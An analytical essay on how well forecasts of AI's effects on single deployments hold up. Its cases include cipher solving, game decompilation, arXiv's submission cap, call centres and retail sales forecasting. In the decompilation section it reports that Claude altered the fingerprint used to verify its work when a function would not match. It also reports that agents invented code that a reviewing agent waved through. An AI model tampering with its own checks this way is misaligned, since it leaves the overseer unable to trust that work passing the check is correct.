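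He asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the solution. Tomokiyo said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the ciphers on his list since mid-September. He expects some of the others to remain unsolved for years because AI has less relevant data to work with. In November, *Un dispaccio nazista rimasto segreto per 85 anni decifrato in 10 ore* (Sciortino, 2026) described a Bloomberg employee with no experience who used GPT-6 Astra to read a 1941 message encrypted with Germany's Enigma machine.

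A forecaster with good measures of what the models could do might have predicted many of these solutions. Researchers were already developing specialised AI for ciphers. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Fable Solves a Historical Cipher*, notes that AI is good at problems that involve a lot of searching and testing, and a possible key to a long cipher is easy to test because a wrong one almost always produces gibberish.

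In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how long is long enough. If each letter of the alphabet stands for another, there are 26! possible keys, or about 2⁸⁸. English is so repetitive that each extra letter of text rules out all but about one in 2^3.2, or one in nine, of the wrong keys that still look plausible. So:

letters needed for a single sensible reading ≈ log₂(26!)/3.2 = 88.4/3.2 ≈ 28

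Claude Fable 5.1 reportedly solved a 370-year-old, two-line cipher in 44 minutes, but one of the first comments on Schneier's post about it links to a purported refutation. With a very short message, a solver can find a reading that makes sense and still be wrong. More complicated ciphers have more keys, so solvers need longer texts to confirm a solution.

It would have been much harder to predict that engineers with no training in the subject would solve most of the list in about a month. It would also have been much harder to predict how the hobbyists who enjoyed working on it would feel, because no measure of a model's ability could have shown whether they wanted their puzzles solved. Tomokiyo was excited by the solutions but had "mixed feelings" because AI had found them so easily. A fellow code-breaker told him, "I feel useless."

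### Old video games

Companies usually sell a game as a finished program and keep the source code, the readable version that programmers write. Fans who want to modify an old game, run it on a new machine or understand how it works have to rebuild that code, a process they call decompilation. In a matching decompilation, the rebuilt code has to produce a program identical to the original, byte for byte. For a moderately sized game, this used to take a team of volunteers years.

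The exact match also makes the work unusually suitable for AI. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that the match gives an agent a clear pass or fail, so the agent can keep trying for hours without a person grading its work. Suppose an agent gets a function (a small unit of a program) right on 10% of its attempts. In 30 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct version is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, and the check is what lets anyone tell which attempts are right.

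A model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a benchmark for working out what compiled programs do. GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 55.9% of the problems on one attempt and 68.7% within four. If every attempt had an independent 55.9% chance of success, it would have solved about 96% within four. The newer GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on one attempt and 99.2% within four, leaving under 1% unsolved, compared with 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

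*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a three-month project to rebuild a popular first-person shooter with AI agents. After a month, the agents had decompiled about 80% of the game, and its menu appeared and its maps loaded. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong because the agents had invented some logic and removed other parts. Another agent was supposed to review their work, but it often accepted their written explanations instead of comparing the code with the original. The team concluded that it needed an automatic test of whether each function matched the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83% of the game's functions now match byte for byte.

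An agent may also tamper with the check on its work. Chris Lewis, who was decompiling the Nintendo 64 game *Snowboard Kids 2*, used a digital fingerprint of the original game to verify each new version. When Claude couldn't get one function to match, it changed the fingerprint. Lewis had to undo all the work that followed, and then blocked Claude from editing the fingerprint.

Lewis also wrote down his forecasts during the project, so the outcome can't have influenced them. He reported in *The Unexpected Effectiveness of One-Shot Decompilation with Claude* that three weeks of unattended work by Claude had achieved more than the previous three months. He estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could eventually match about 79% of the game's functions. Willison (2025) linked to this post on 6 December 2025, ten months before game decompilation by AI became widespread news.

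By early 2026 the project was about 75% complete and progressing very slowly. In *The Long Tail of LLM-Assisted Decompilation*, Lewis reasonably thought it had stalled, "this time perhaps for good". Claude gave up on very large functions and did badly on graphics and mathematics, and after months neither he nor Claude had managed to decompile one function of only 86 instructions. He added that new models might change this.

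Lewis reports in *Snowboard Kids 2 is 100% Decompiled* that decompiling the game took a little under two years. A newer model, Codex 5.5, seemed the most effective on the last ten functions, though other volunteers also contributed significantly to them. Lewis then finished decompiling the original *Snowboard Kids* in 84 days.

His 79% was a good estimate of what Opus 4.5 could do, and a forecaster who had measured that model perfectly would probably have agreed with him. To predict the outcome, the forecaster would also have needed to know how good the next models would be at the hardest functions.

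### Why the tracker closed

Lewis had tracked his progress on decomp.dev, a website with progress bars and leaderboards for decompilation projects. On 15 October 2026 the site announced that it was shutting down, but the shutdown was partial. The site's creator, Luke Street, removed the public index and stopped accepting new projects but kept the pages of existing ones (Kicevski, 2026, *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*).

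*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) attributes the closure to AI making the work too easy. According to VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Street doesn't see AI as the main problem and says that careful use can greatly speed up the work. Street objects mostly to what people did with it. Some copied unfinished projects and completed the copies with AI, without contributing to the originals. Others took code that volunteers were still working on and rushed out barely functional PC versions.

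The progress bars had encouraged volunteers when every fraction of a percent took real effort. Once people could raise the numbers by paying for more AI, Street thought the bars had turned decompilation into "a hollow numbers game". Street was also a lone hobbyist who couldn't enforce standards across hundreds of projects.

The matching test can establish that the code behaves like the original, but not that anyone understands it. For Street, understanding the games was the main purpose of the hobby. In his post about letting Claude work unattended, Lewis had warned that exact but ugly matches were little better than the raw machine instructions for someone who wanted to learn from them. An agent can produce thousands of functions that pass the test but that people still have to read and tidy up.

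By early 2026, a forecaster could have used Lewis's results to predict that AI would soon finish many of these projects. To predict the closure, they would also have needed to know that one person ran the site, that its leaderboards would reward copying, and that volunteers would resent it. Even then, the outcome could have been different. McClure (2026) reports in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some decompilation communities have given up. But Lewis, who used AI heavily, said the community had mattered more to his project than any model.

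The deployment succeeded for someone who used AI to get an old game running on a PC. Testing the model or surveying its users would show that success, but not the effect on a volunteer who had spent three years trying to do the same and now saw little reason to finish. To find such effects, a forecaster has to ask who else is already doing the work, and why.

### More papers than moderators could handle

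Researchers post papers on arXiv, a free online server, often before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives the number of submissions in three Septembers:

| Month | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
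| September 2026 | 40,363 | 40% |

There were 63% more submissions in September 2026 than the roughly 24,700 there would have been if growth had continued at the earlier rate. These submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five submissions. Boboris says that AI tools are contributing to the increase, though it's impossible to tell from the totals alone how much of it they caused.

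From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris called this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. The next day, the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applied only to the person submitting a paper, not to all its authors, and predicted that large collaborations would get around it by sharing out the submissions. For example, four co-authors who write eight papers a month can still post all eight if each submits two.

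October set another record, with about 42,000 new papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The cap may still have had some effect. Submissions per day rose by only about 1% from September, and at the recent growth rate of 40% a year they would have risen by nearly 3%. One month of data is too little to tell, especially since submissions vary with the academic calendar. The total also doesn't show whether collaborations did what telescoper predicted or whether most of the growth came from people who submit only one or two papers.

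Here AI had made the work much easier to produce but not to check. A computer can compare two versions of a game in seconds, but a moderator has to look at a paper. Similarly, in the firms where developers wrote more code with AI, reviews took longer. A forecaster who knew how well language models could write could reasonably have predicted that any free service with human screeners would come under pressure. But the size of the increase depended on how many researchers used the tools and what they gained from extra papers. ArXiv also chose to impose the cap when it could have charged a fee or recruited more moderators instead.

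The cap also affects people who did nothing to overload the system, and even rejected papers count towards the two. Avasthi (2026) objects that it limits what enters the scientific record to what volunteers have time to screen, even though researchers with AI can now produce good results faster. That is a real drawback, but more papers are of little use if nobody has time to screen them, and a temporary limit seems reasonable while arXiv looks for a better method. A more lasting solution would have to reduce the work of screening or give authors a reason to submit less.

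### Why it all looks obvious now

After an event, people tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff told one group nothing about how the war ended, and told each of four other groups that a different one of these outcomes had happened.

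| Outcome | Estimate by people told nothing | Estimate by people told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The British won, so three of the groups had been told a false outcome, but every group judged the outcome it was told to be more likely. Because an outcome could reasonably be taken as evidence that it had been likely all along, Fischhoff also asked people to answer as they would have without knowing it, and their estimates were still too high. Participants also gave more weight to the facts in the account that fitted the outcome they had been told.

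The same thing can easily happen with Lewis's project. Now that the game is finished, the automatic check looks decisive. In early 2026, the person who knew the project best thought the large functions and difficult mathematics were at least as important. If new models had not solved them, his explanation of why AI had stalled at 75% would now look just as obvious.

There are good reasons to think AI tends to take over tasks that are easy to check, because an agent can make many attempts and keep the one that works. Hindsight can also make these cases look like evidence for a strict rule that such tasks go first. But easy checking doesn't help if the model never produces a right answer, as with the last functions in Lewis's project before better models arrived. Someone also has to want the task done and pay for the attempts. And arXiv filled up with papers even though they take a lot of work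 to check, because authors could submit them without checking them well.

Successes chosen after the fact can't show how often the rule fails. To test it, a forecaster could list 50 tasks that AI can't yet do, rate how easy each one is to check, and publish the list before the next models come out. If models then master the easily checked tasks sooner than equally difficult tasks that are harder to check, the rule is useful. Even so, it would not have helped Street foresee the copied projects.

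## Whether specific forecasts really fail more often

The closure of decomp.dev, the slowdown METR found and the stalled robotaxis are well known partly because few people expected them. That makes them poor evidence of how often forecasts fail, since people write little about deployments that go as planned. To find out whether forecasts about single deployments fail more often than trend forecasts, someone has to collect both kinds in advance and score them by the same rule. Forecasters have done this for shop sales but mostly not for AI.

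### Sales of everything and sales of one thing

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, describe a contest in which 5,507 teams tried to predict daily sales at Walmart, the American retailer, over 28 days. The data covered 3,049 products in 10 stores. Each team forecast the sales of every product in every store, and the organisers added these up to get forecasts for departments, stores, states and the total. The broad and narrow forecasts therefore came from the same people on the same date, and the organisers scored them all in the same way:

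scaled error = √(average squared forecast error / average squared change in past sales from one day to the next)

A score of 1 means the forecast missed by about as much as sales usually change from one day to the next. The table shows the winning team's scores at six of the twelve levels.

| What the team forecast | Number of series | Winner's scaled error |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 1 | 0.199 |
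| Sales in one state | 3 | 0.310 |
| Sales in one store | 10 | 0.400 |
| One department in one store | 70 | 0.573 |
| One product in all stores | 3,049 | 0.966 |
| One product in one store | 30,490 | 0.884 |

By this measure, the winner's error was more than four times as large for one product in one store as for total sales. Makridakis and colleagues explain that trends and seasonal patterns dominate the totals, while sales of a single product are erratic and often zero. Many of the errors for individual products also cancel when added up, as the independent errors of 100 hospitals do.

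Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule, though. Suppose a product's daily sales vary at random around a constant average, with a standard deviation of σ. The best possible forecast is the average, which typically misses by σ. The difference between two random days has a variance of 2σ², so sales typically change by √2 × σ from one day to the next. Dividing the typical miss by the typical change gives the best score anyone can expect, 1/√2, or about 0.71. Total sales follow a weekly pattern, so their daily changes are large but easy to predict, and a competent forecaster can score far below 1.

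Comparing the teams' scores with those of a good simple method avoids this problem, because the daily changes affect both equally. The best of the organisers' own methods was a version of exponential smoothing, which forecasts from past sales and gives recent days more weight. The top 50 teams beat it by 40% on total sales but by only about 3% on single products, so their skill helped far less with the narrow forecasts.

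Errors don't always grow as forecasts get narrower. The winner did slightly worse at forecasting a product's total sales across all ten stores than its sales in one store. This may be because adding up the stores' sales smooths out random daily changes, which shrinks the number the error is divided by, but doesn't smooth out changes that affect every store at once, such as a price cut.

*Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026) reports two clearer exceptions among nine sets of sales data from four retailers. Its recommended forecast did worse on single items than on stores and larger groups in seven of the nine, including the M5 data (0.856 against 0.591, where lower is better). But it did better on single items for soft drinks (0.547 against 0.754) and snack crackers (0.508 against 1.071). Soft drinks were the most heavily promoted category in the study. Promotions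 could have shifted the sales of many drinks together, in which case the errors would add up in the larger groups instead of cancelling.

These results support the claim about AI only by analogy. A sales forecaster has years of daily records for the same product in the same store, whereas a hospital installing its first triage tool has no comparable records, so its forecast may be harder than any in M5. But the hospital will measure waits over thousands of visits, which averages out much of the randomness that makes one product's daily sales hard to predict. The broad forecasts differ too. The trend in Walmart's total sales was unlikely to change within 28 days, while AI trends depend on a few companies and can speed up within a year.

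### Trend forecasts that were too low

AI trends did speed up, and most forecasters missed it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts with progress over the 18 months to October 2026. His own came from a March 2025 article, in which he argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and from formal forecasts he had made for LEAP, a panel that regularly asks experts about AI.

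| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
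| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more optimistic about both benchmarks than most people, so the typical forecaster missed by even more. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who expected these leaders' six-month predictions to come true within six to 18 months would have done quite well.

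The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027.

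Todd's misses don't count as separate pieces of evidence, because one judgement lowered many of his forecasts. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he had often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The timing of the scoring also favours his conclusion, because a forecast for December can be proved too low early, but not too high until December is over. By September 2026, FrontierMath results had already exceeded a forecast of 32% by December. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may well turn out to be too high, but in October he couldn't yet count it as a miss.

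Forecasters showed the same bias on benchmarks in an earlier tournament, held in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, across three benchmarks and a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50, and experts $3.50.

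The same tournament shows that broad forecasts can involve little skill. Across the 38 questions with known answers, which also covered weapons and energy, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

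A 2023 analysis published by the funder Open Philanthropy covered 69 resolved AI questions on the forecasting website Metaculus. The site's combined forecasts were too low for benchmark scores but too high for computing power and numbers of research papers. These errors balanced out, so the analysis found no overall bias. The forecasts were only slightly better than chance, and worse than the site's average across all subjects, even though the questions were about broad indicators and there was prize money for accuracy.

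Trend forecasts about AI have often been badly wrong, but mostly about the size or speed of a change. Forecasters correctly expected benchmark scores and revenue to rise. Most also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, which Todd counts as correct. The experts in METR's trial, by contrast, predicted that AI would save time, but the work took longer with it. This may be a real difference between the two kinds of forecast, since benchmark scores have already been rising for years when people forecast them, while a new deployment has no past trend to extend.

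### Sixty-nine graded predictions

A better test would compare forecasts by the same people at both levels. The closest thing to that is a list in the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026). The report reviews the field each year, and its writers publish up to ten predictions per edition and grade them a year later. Since 2018 they have graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partly right and 23 misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right ones.

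Some of the predictions are about money across a whole sector, such as one that investment in humanoid robots would fall. (It rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion.) Others are about a single named company, such as one that the chip company NVIDIA would not complete its purchase of Arm, which was correct. Sorting the list by subject gives these totals:

| Subject of the prediction | Hits | Partly right | Misses | Share of hits |
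|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total money going into a sector | 2 | 0 | 3 | 40% |
| What one named company would do or how it would fare | 5 | 2 | 5 | 42% |
| Everything else | 26 | 11 | 15 | 50% |

The broad predictions did no better than those about single companies, but the numbers are too small to settle anything. With two hits out of five, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. With five out of 12, it could be anywhere from about 15% to 72%. Some predictions could also go in a different row. (One said that competitors would fail to dent NVIDIA's market position, which is arguably a forecast about the whole chip market.)

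Most of the predictions in the last row say that something will happen at least once, somewhere. For example, the writers correctly predicted in 2023 that a Hollywood-grade production would use generative AI for visual effects. Such a prediction is specific about the event but can come true in many ways. If each of 50 studios has an independent 5% chance of doing something, a forecast that names one studio has a 5% chance of being right, but the chance that at least one studio does it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

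But a forecaster who said "no" to each of the 50 studios would be right 95% of the time. The success rate depends on how people phrase their predictions as well as how hard the subject is to predict. Writers who want interesting predictions tend to choose uncertain events, at any level.

Hardly any of the 69 forecasts concern the kind of deployment that matters to a hospital or a software team. One of the closest was that a major retailer would report over 5% of its online sales from AI agents that shop for customers, while spending on advertising by such agents reached $5 billion. The writers graded it a miss because they found no evidence for either part. Even that forecast did not name the retailer or cover whether the agents would be good for the retailer or its customers.

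### Call centres

Predictions about jobs have often focused on customer support. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that it would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). Whether his prediction looks right so far depends on whether one looks at a company, a country or the world.

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again while keeping the assistant. A forecast that AI would take over most of Klarna's customer chats was right, but one that the company would no longer need to hire people for the job was wrong.

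In the Philippines, where foreign companies have long sent such work, employment grew. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) reports a trade group's count of 1.68 million full-time workers in contact centres and related services, up about 4%, or roughly 60,000 people, in 2025. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts the wider outsourcing industry, which includes information technology, at about 1.9 million workers and $40 billion in revenue. The growth may not last, as *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that revenue from abroad is still rising but employment is growing more slowly.

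Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, estimates in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call center employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier.

These figures can all be right. Suppose a company closes a call centre with 100 workers in Ohio and opens one in Manila that needs only 90 because AI answers the simple questions. Employment rises by 90 in the Philippines but falls by 10 worldwide. This would also explain why Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* reports rapid growth in overseas call centres during a worldwide decline, although the sources may also count different kinds of work.

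Call centres are a counterexample to the idea that broad forecasts are safer. At the end of 2023, extending the worldwide trend would have meant predicting more growth, because employment had risen in every year-on-year comparison since 2009. That forecast would have been wrong about the direction worldwide, though the same method would have got it right for the Philippines. Altman's statement, taken as a forecast for the next few years, would have been right about the direction worldwide but would have greatly overestimated the size of the change, and it would have been wrong about the direction in the Philippines.

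That is only one industry, and Altman's forecast, as Sellers quotes it, has no date, so he could still claim to be right if customer support jobs disappeared in 2035. Hinton's advice about radiologists did include a range of years.

### Ninety percent of the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months.

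The deadline for the 90% forecast was September 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's website for tracking prominent predictions, grades it as missed. That grade is fair if "the code" means all code written anywhere, by people or machines. In the METR trial of early 2025, developers accepted fewer than half of their AI tool's suggestions, and many programmers elsewhere weren't using AI at all.

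In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 90% of the company's own code contributions that September, 18 months after Amodei spoke and a year after his deadline. Anthropic may have passed 90% earlier, since the figure covers only one month. The 18-month gap fits Todd's rule of thumb that what company leaders predict for the next six months takes six to 18 months.

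Here a narrow reading of the forecast was more accurate than a broad one. Amodei knew his own company's tools, staff and plans, and could influence how fast they changed. He knew much less about the banks, governments and small firms that also write code. Someone inside a deployment may therefore be able to forecast it better than they can forecast the industry average. The averaging argument implies the opposite for an outsider who knows nothing about the local conditions.

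Anthropic is also about the most favourable place to test such a claim, so its 90% is a poor estimate for other companies. The share of code that AI writes is also a weak measure of how much more work gets done. In the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, the extra code led to hardly any extra finished work. A forecaster could therefore have been exactly right about the 90% and still badly wrong about how much it would help a software team.

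### Why the failure rates are hard to compare

The success rate of AI forecasts depends heavily on who compiles the list. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes only predictions that turned out false or are still open, so its success rate is zero by design. One entry is Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 prediction that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, which did not happen until 1997. AI Forecast Ledger looks for the "loudest" predictions, and one of the five it has settled came true. The State of AI Report grades every prediction its own writers made and has a success rate of 48%.

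Press coverage can make narrow forecasts seem to fail more often than broad ones even if both fail equally often. Suppose both kinds fail 30% of the time, and companies make 1,000 narrow forecasts about their own deployments. If journalists write about 20% of the failures but only 2% of the successes, readers hear about 60 failures and 14 successes, an apparent failure rate of 81%. Broad forecasts, such as those of benchmark scores or total revenue, are fewer and more public, so people can check nearly all of them, and readers see a failure rate close to the true 30%.

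The bias can also go the other way. A vendor has good reason to publish a study of a hospital where its software worked and to keep quiet about one where it didn't. Many companies never write down what they expect from a tool, and can decide afterwards that they got it. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger, so a simple adjustment to the failure rate can't correct for them.

Even careful graders have to interpret vague wording. The State of AI Report once predicted that a small image-recognition model would match the record score of 90.88% on a standard test, and later counted the prediction as correct because a model scored 89.53%. A stricter grader would have called it a near miss, and a few such decisions could reverse the order of the rows in the table above.

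People also measure errors on different scales. METR's experts expected tasks to take 38% less time with AI, but the tasks took 19% more, about 1.9 times as long as predicted. Todd expected AI to solve 32% of the FrontierMath problems, and it solved 94%, about 2.9 times as many. Measured by failures, his forecast was off by a factor of about 11, because he expected AI to fail on 68% of the problems and it failed on 6%. By these measures the benchmark forecast was worse than the one about developers. Yet the experts got the direction wrong, which is probably the more serious mistake for someone deciding whether to buy the tool.

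M5's organisers solved this problem by dividing each error by the usual changes in past sales. A forecaster can do the same for benchmark scores and revenue, which have a history, but not for a tool that a hospital has never used. Comparing each forecast with a simple alternative, such as "nothing will change", would work for both. METR's experts did worse than that alternative, because their forecast of 38% less time was further from the result than no change. Todd's forecast of FrontierMath scores was far too low, but it was closer than a forecast of no change.

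The evidence that narrow forecasts fail more often is therefore strong for shop sales and weak for AI. The averaging argument is a good reason to expect this pattern where errors are mostly independent. But AI forecasters have made large correlated errors about benchmarks, and the worldwide trend in call centres reversed while the Philippine industry kept growing. It seems more likely than not that people get the direction of an effect wrong more often for single deployments than for benchmark scores or revenue, simply because those have risen so steadily, but there is no good evidence that they misjudge its size more often.

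Researchers could test directly whether specific forecasts fail more often. Before 100 hospitals install a triage tool, they could ask the same people to predict how waiting times will change at each hospital and on average across all 100. They would then publish every result, including the unremarkable ones, and compare both sets of forecasts with a prediction of no change. Each study would produce only one average to score, so they would have to repeat it with other tools before they could say how often the broad forecasts fail.

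## Ways to forecast a single deployment, and their limits

A hospital that has to decide on a triage tool this year can't wait for researchers to compare forecasts at 100 other hospitals. It can look at how similar tools have performed, run a pilot, test the tool on its own records, or introduce it gradually and withdraw it if things go wrong. For some rare failures, a developer can also extrapolate from tests in which the failure never happened.

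### Similar cases

People who plan a project tend to concentrate on its details and expect too much of it. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended starting from a reference class of similar past projects and adjusting from there. If the errors are independent, the best way to combine the two is:

forecast = w × class average + (1 − w) × planners' estimate, where w = e²/(e² + c²)

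Here e is the typical error of the planners' estimates, and c is the typical difference between one case and the class average. Suppose the hospital's planners expect the tool to shorten stays by 15%. If such estimates are usually off by about 10 percentage points, and cases typically differ from the class average by about 5 points, then w is 100/125, or 0.8, and the class average counts four times as much as the planners' estimate.

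| Reference class | Average reduction | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI triage tools in emergency departments | 5% | 7% |
| Software that speeds up one step of a longer hospital process | 0% | 3% |
| Hospitals in the vendor's advertising | 12% | 13% |

The 5% is close to what Levin and the Mayo Clinic trial found, and the 0% matches LungIMPACT's result for time to a CT scan. The 12% is hypothetical.

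The hospital can easily reject the vendor's list, because the vendor selected it for successes. The other two classes both seem reasonable, but one gives a forecast more than twice as high as the other. The choice between them should depend mainly on whether the hospital's fast track has room for more patients, a local fact that no collection of past cases contains. A broader class would have more cases, but they would be less like this hospital. Earlier coding trials misled METR's experts for the same reason.

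Still, this is the cheapest method, and in all three rows it brings the planners' 15% down.

### Pilots and trials

In a pilot, the hospital gets results from its own patients and nurses. It can turn the pilot into a randomised trial by randomly choosing the days when nurses use the tool. Everyone involved should write down a forecast first, as the LungIMPACT team did, to guard against hindsight bias.

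A pilot is much less informative about other hospitals. Suppose it finds an 8% reduction in stays with a standard error of 2 points, and the tool's true effect varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points. A forecast for another hospital then contains the chance variation in the pilot, the peculiarities of the pilot hospital and those of the new one:

standard deviation of the error = √(2² + 5² + 5²) ≈ 7.3 points

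The 95% range runs from a 6% increase in stays to a 22% reduction. Quadrupling the number of patients at the pilot hospital would halve the standard error but cut the 7.3 points only to 7.1. Spreading the original number of patients over five hospitals would cut the 7.3 points to 5.8. A company that plans to sell the tool widely should therefore run several small pilots before a big one.

Results may not carry over to the next version of a system either. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports two live tests at Nubank, a digital bank whose chat agents help customers in Brazil with their cards. Nubank scores satisfaction as the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not. In one test, the bank tried a new agent that could handle more kinds of request. Satisfaction rose by 36.69 points, and the share of customers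 who finished without asking for a person rose by 4.9 points. In a later test, the bank kept this agent but replaced its language model. The share who finished without asking for a person rose by another 8.82 points, but satisfaction did not change significantly.

A manager who had relied on the earlier test would have expected happier customers from the later one. The changes were quite different, since a broader agent can do things for people that a new model in the same agent can't. But a manager would often have to make that kind of comparison, because the vendor has usually changed something by the time a pilot ends.

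Trials also become harder to run as people get used to a tool. METR found this when developers refused to give up AI for half their work.

### Tests built from the use itself

A hospital that can't run a pilot can at least choose tests that measure what its decision depends on. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, give an exact condition for this. Let E(s) be everything the test records about a candidate system s, and let D(s) be the right decision about it. The test is complete for that decision if some rule φ gives:

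D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every candidate s

Test results are enough to base a decision on only if any two candidates with the same results call for the same decision. Suppose two chatbots both score 90% on a medical exam, but only one asks patients about missing symptoms. A hospital should buy that one, but it can't identify it from the exam scores, so it needs another measurement.

Error bars based on benchmark results can miss the deployment outcome most of the time. Mansouri and Arai created artificial data in which the outcome of a deployment depended partly on a property that the benchmark didn't measure. They then used conformal prediction, which uses past errors to put a range around each new prediction, designed to contain the true value 95% of the time. Ranges based on past errors in predicting the property the benchmark did measure contained its true value 94.98% of the time, but contained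 the deployment outcome only 10.07% of the time. Ranges based on past errors in predicting the deployment outcome itself contained it 94.42% of the time.

The error in predicting a deployment outcome can be as large as:

δ + R × g

δ is the largest error on the properties the benchmark measures, g is how strongly the outcome depends on an unmeasured property, and R is how much that property can vary among candidates with the same results. Suppose a tool needs a score of 70 in use and the hospital predicts 75. If δ is 2 and g is 0, the true score is between 73 and 77, and the hospital can go ahead. If g is 1 and R is 10, it is anywhere from 63 to 87. A perfect benchmark would reduce δ to 0, but the range would still be 65 to 85. In the artificial data with δ at 0, the share of candidates that the benchmark could settle fell from 100% when g was 0 to 45.4% when g was 1.

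Mansouri and Arai built the gap into their data, so a buyer can't use the 10.07% to judge how misleading a real chatbot benchmark is. Their real data come mostly from toxicology and materials science. In one example, researchers have predictions of a material's formation energy but need to know whether its band gap, an electrical property, is above a threshold. Guessing from the energy gave the wrong answer for 20.3% of materials. A more cautious rule was to guess only when all similar past materials agreed, and to measure the band gap of the rest. This cut the errors to 0.128%, but it meant measuring about 97.5% of the materials, so most of the improvement came from measuring the band gap instead of predicting it.

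That is expensive but can be worth it. In this example, measuring was worthwhile whenever it cost less than 20.7% of the cost of a wrong decision. If a hospital faced the same odds and a bad purchase would cost it $500,000, it should be willing to pay up to about $100,000 for a pilot that settled the question.

The unmeasured property is often how people behave. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) proposes measuring it through FRAME, a shared testing service based at Virginia State University. Large panels of people would work through realistic tasks with a commercial AI system and describe what they did, including when they ignored its advice or gave up. Scripted chatbot sessions would go through the same tasks, and the difference between the two would show how much depends on the users. A transport company could learn which steps in rerouting freight still need a dispatcher.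 Bean and colleagues' medical trial followed much the same plan and found a very large difference. But FRAME is still under development and has no results yet. For high-risk uses, its panels would do stand-in tasks, so a company would also have to check that its own staff behave the same way under pressure.

Simulated users are cheaper than panels. Nubank screened changes to its agents with Snowglobe, a simulator made by Guardrails AI. Two Guardrails AI employees co-authored the study. Language models play customers with different goals and manners, and the simulator generates the replies that the bank's internal systems would give, so an agent can go through the steps of cancelling a card without affecting a real one. A batch of 100 conversations takes under ten minutes.

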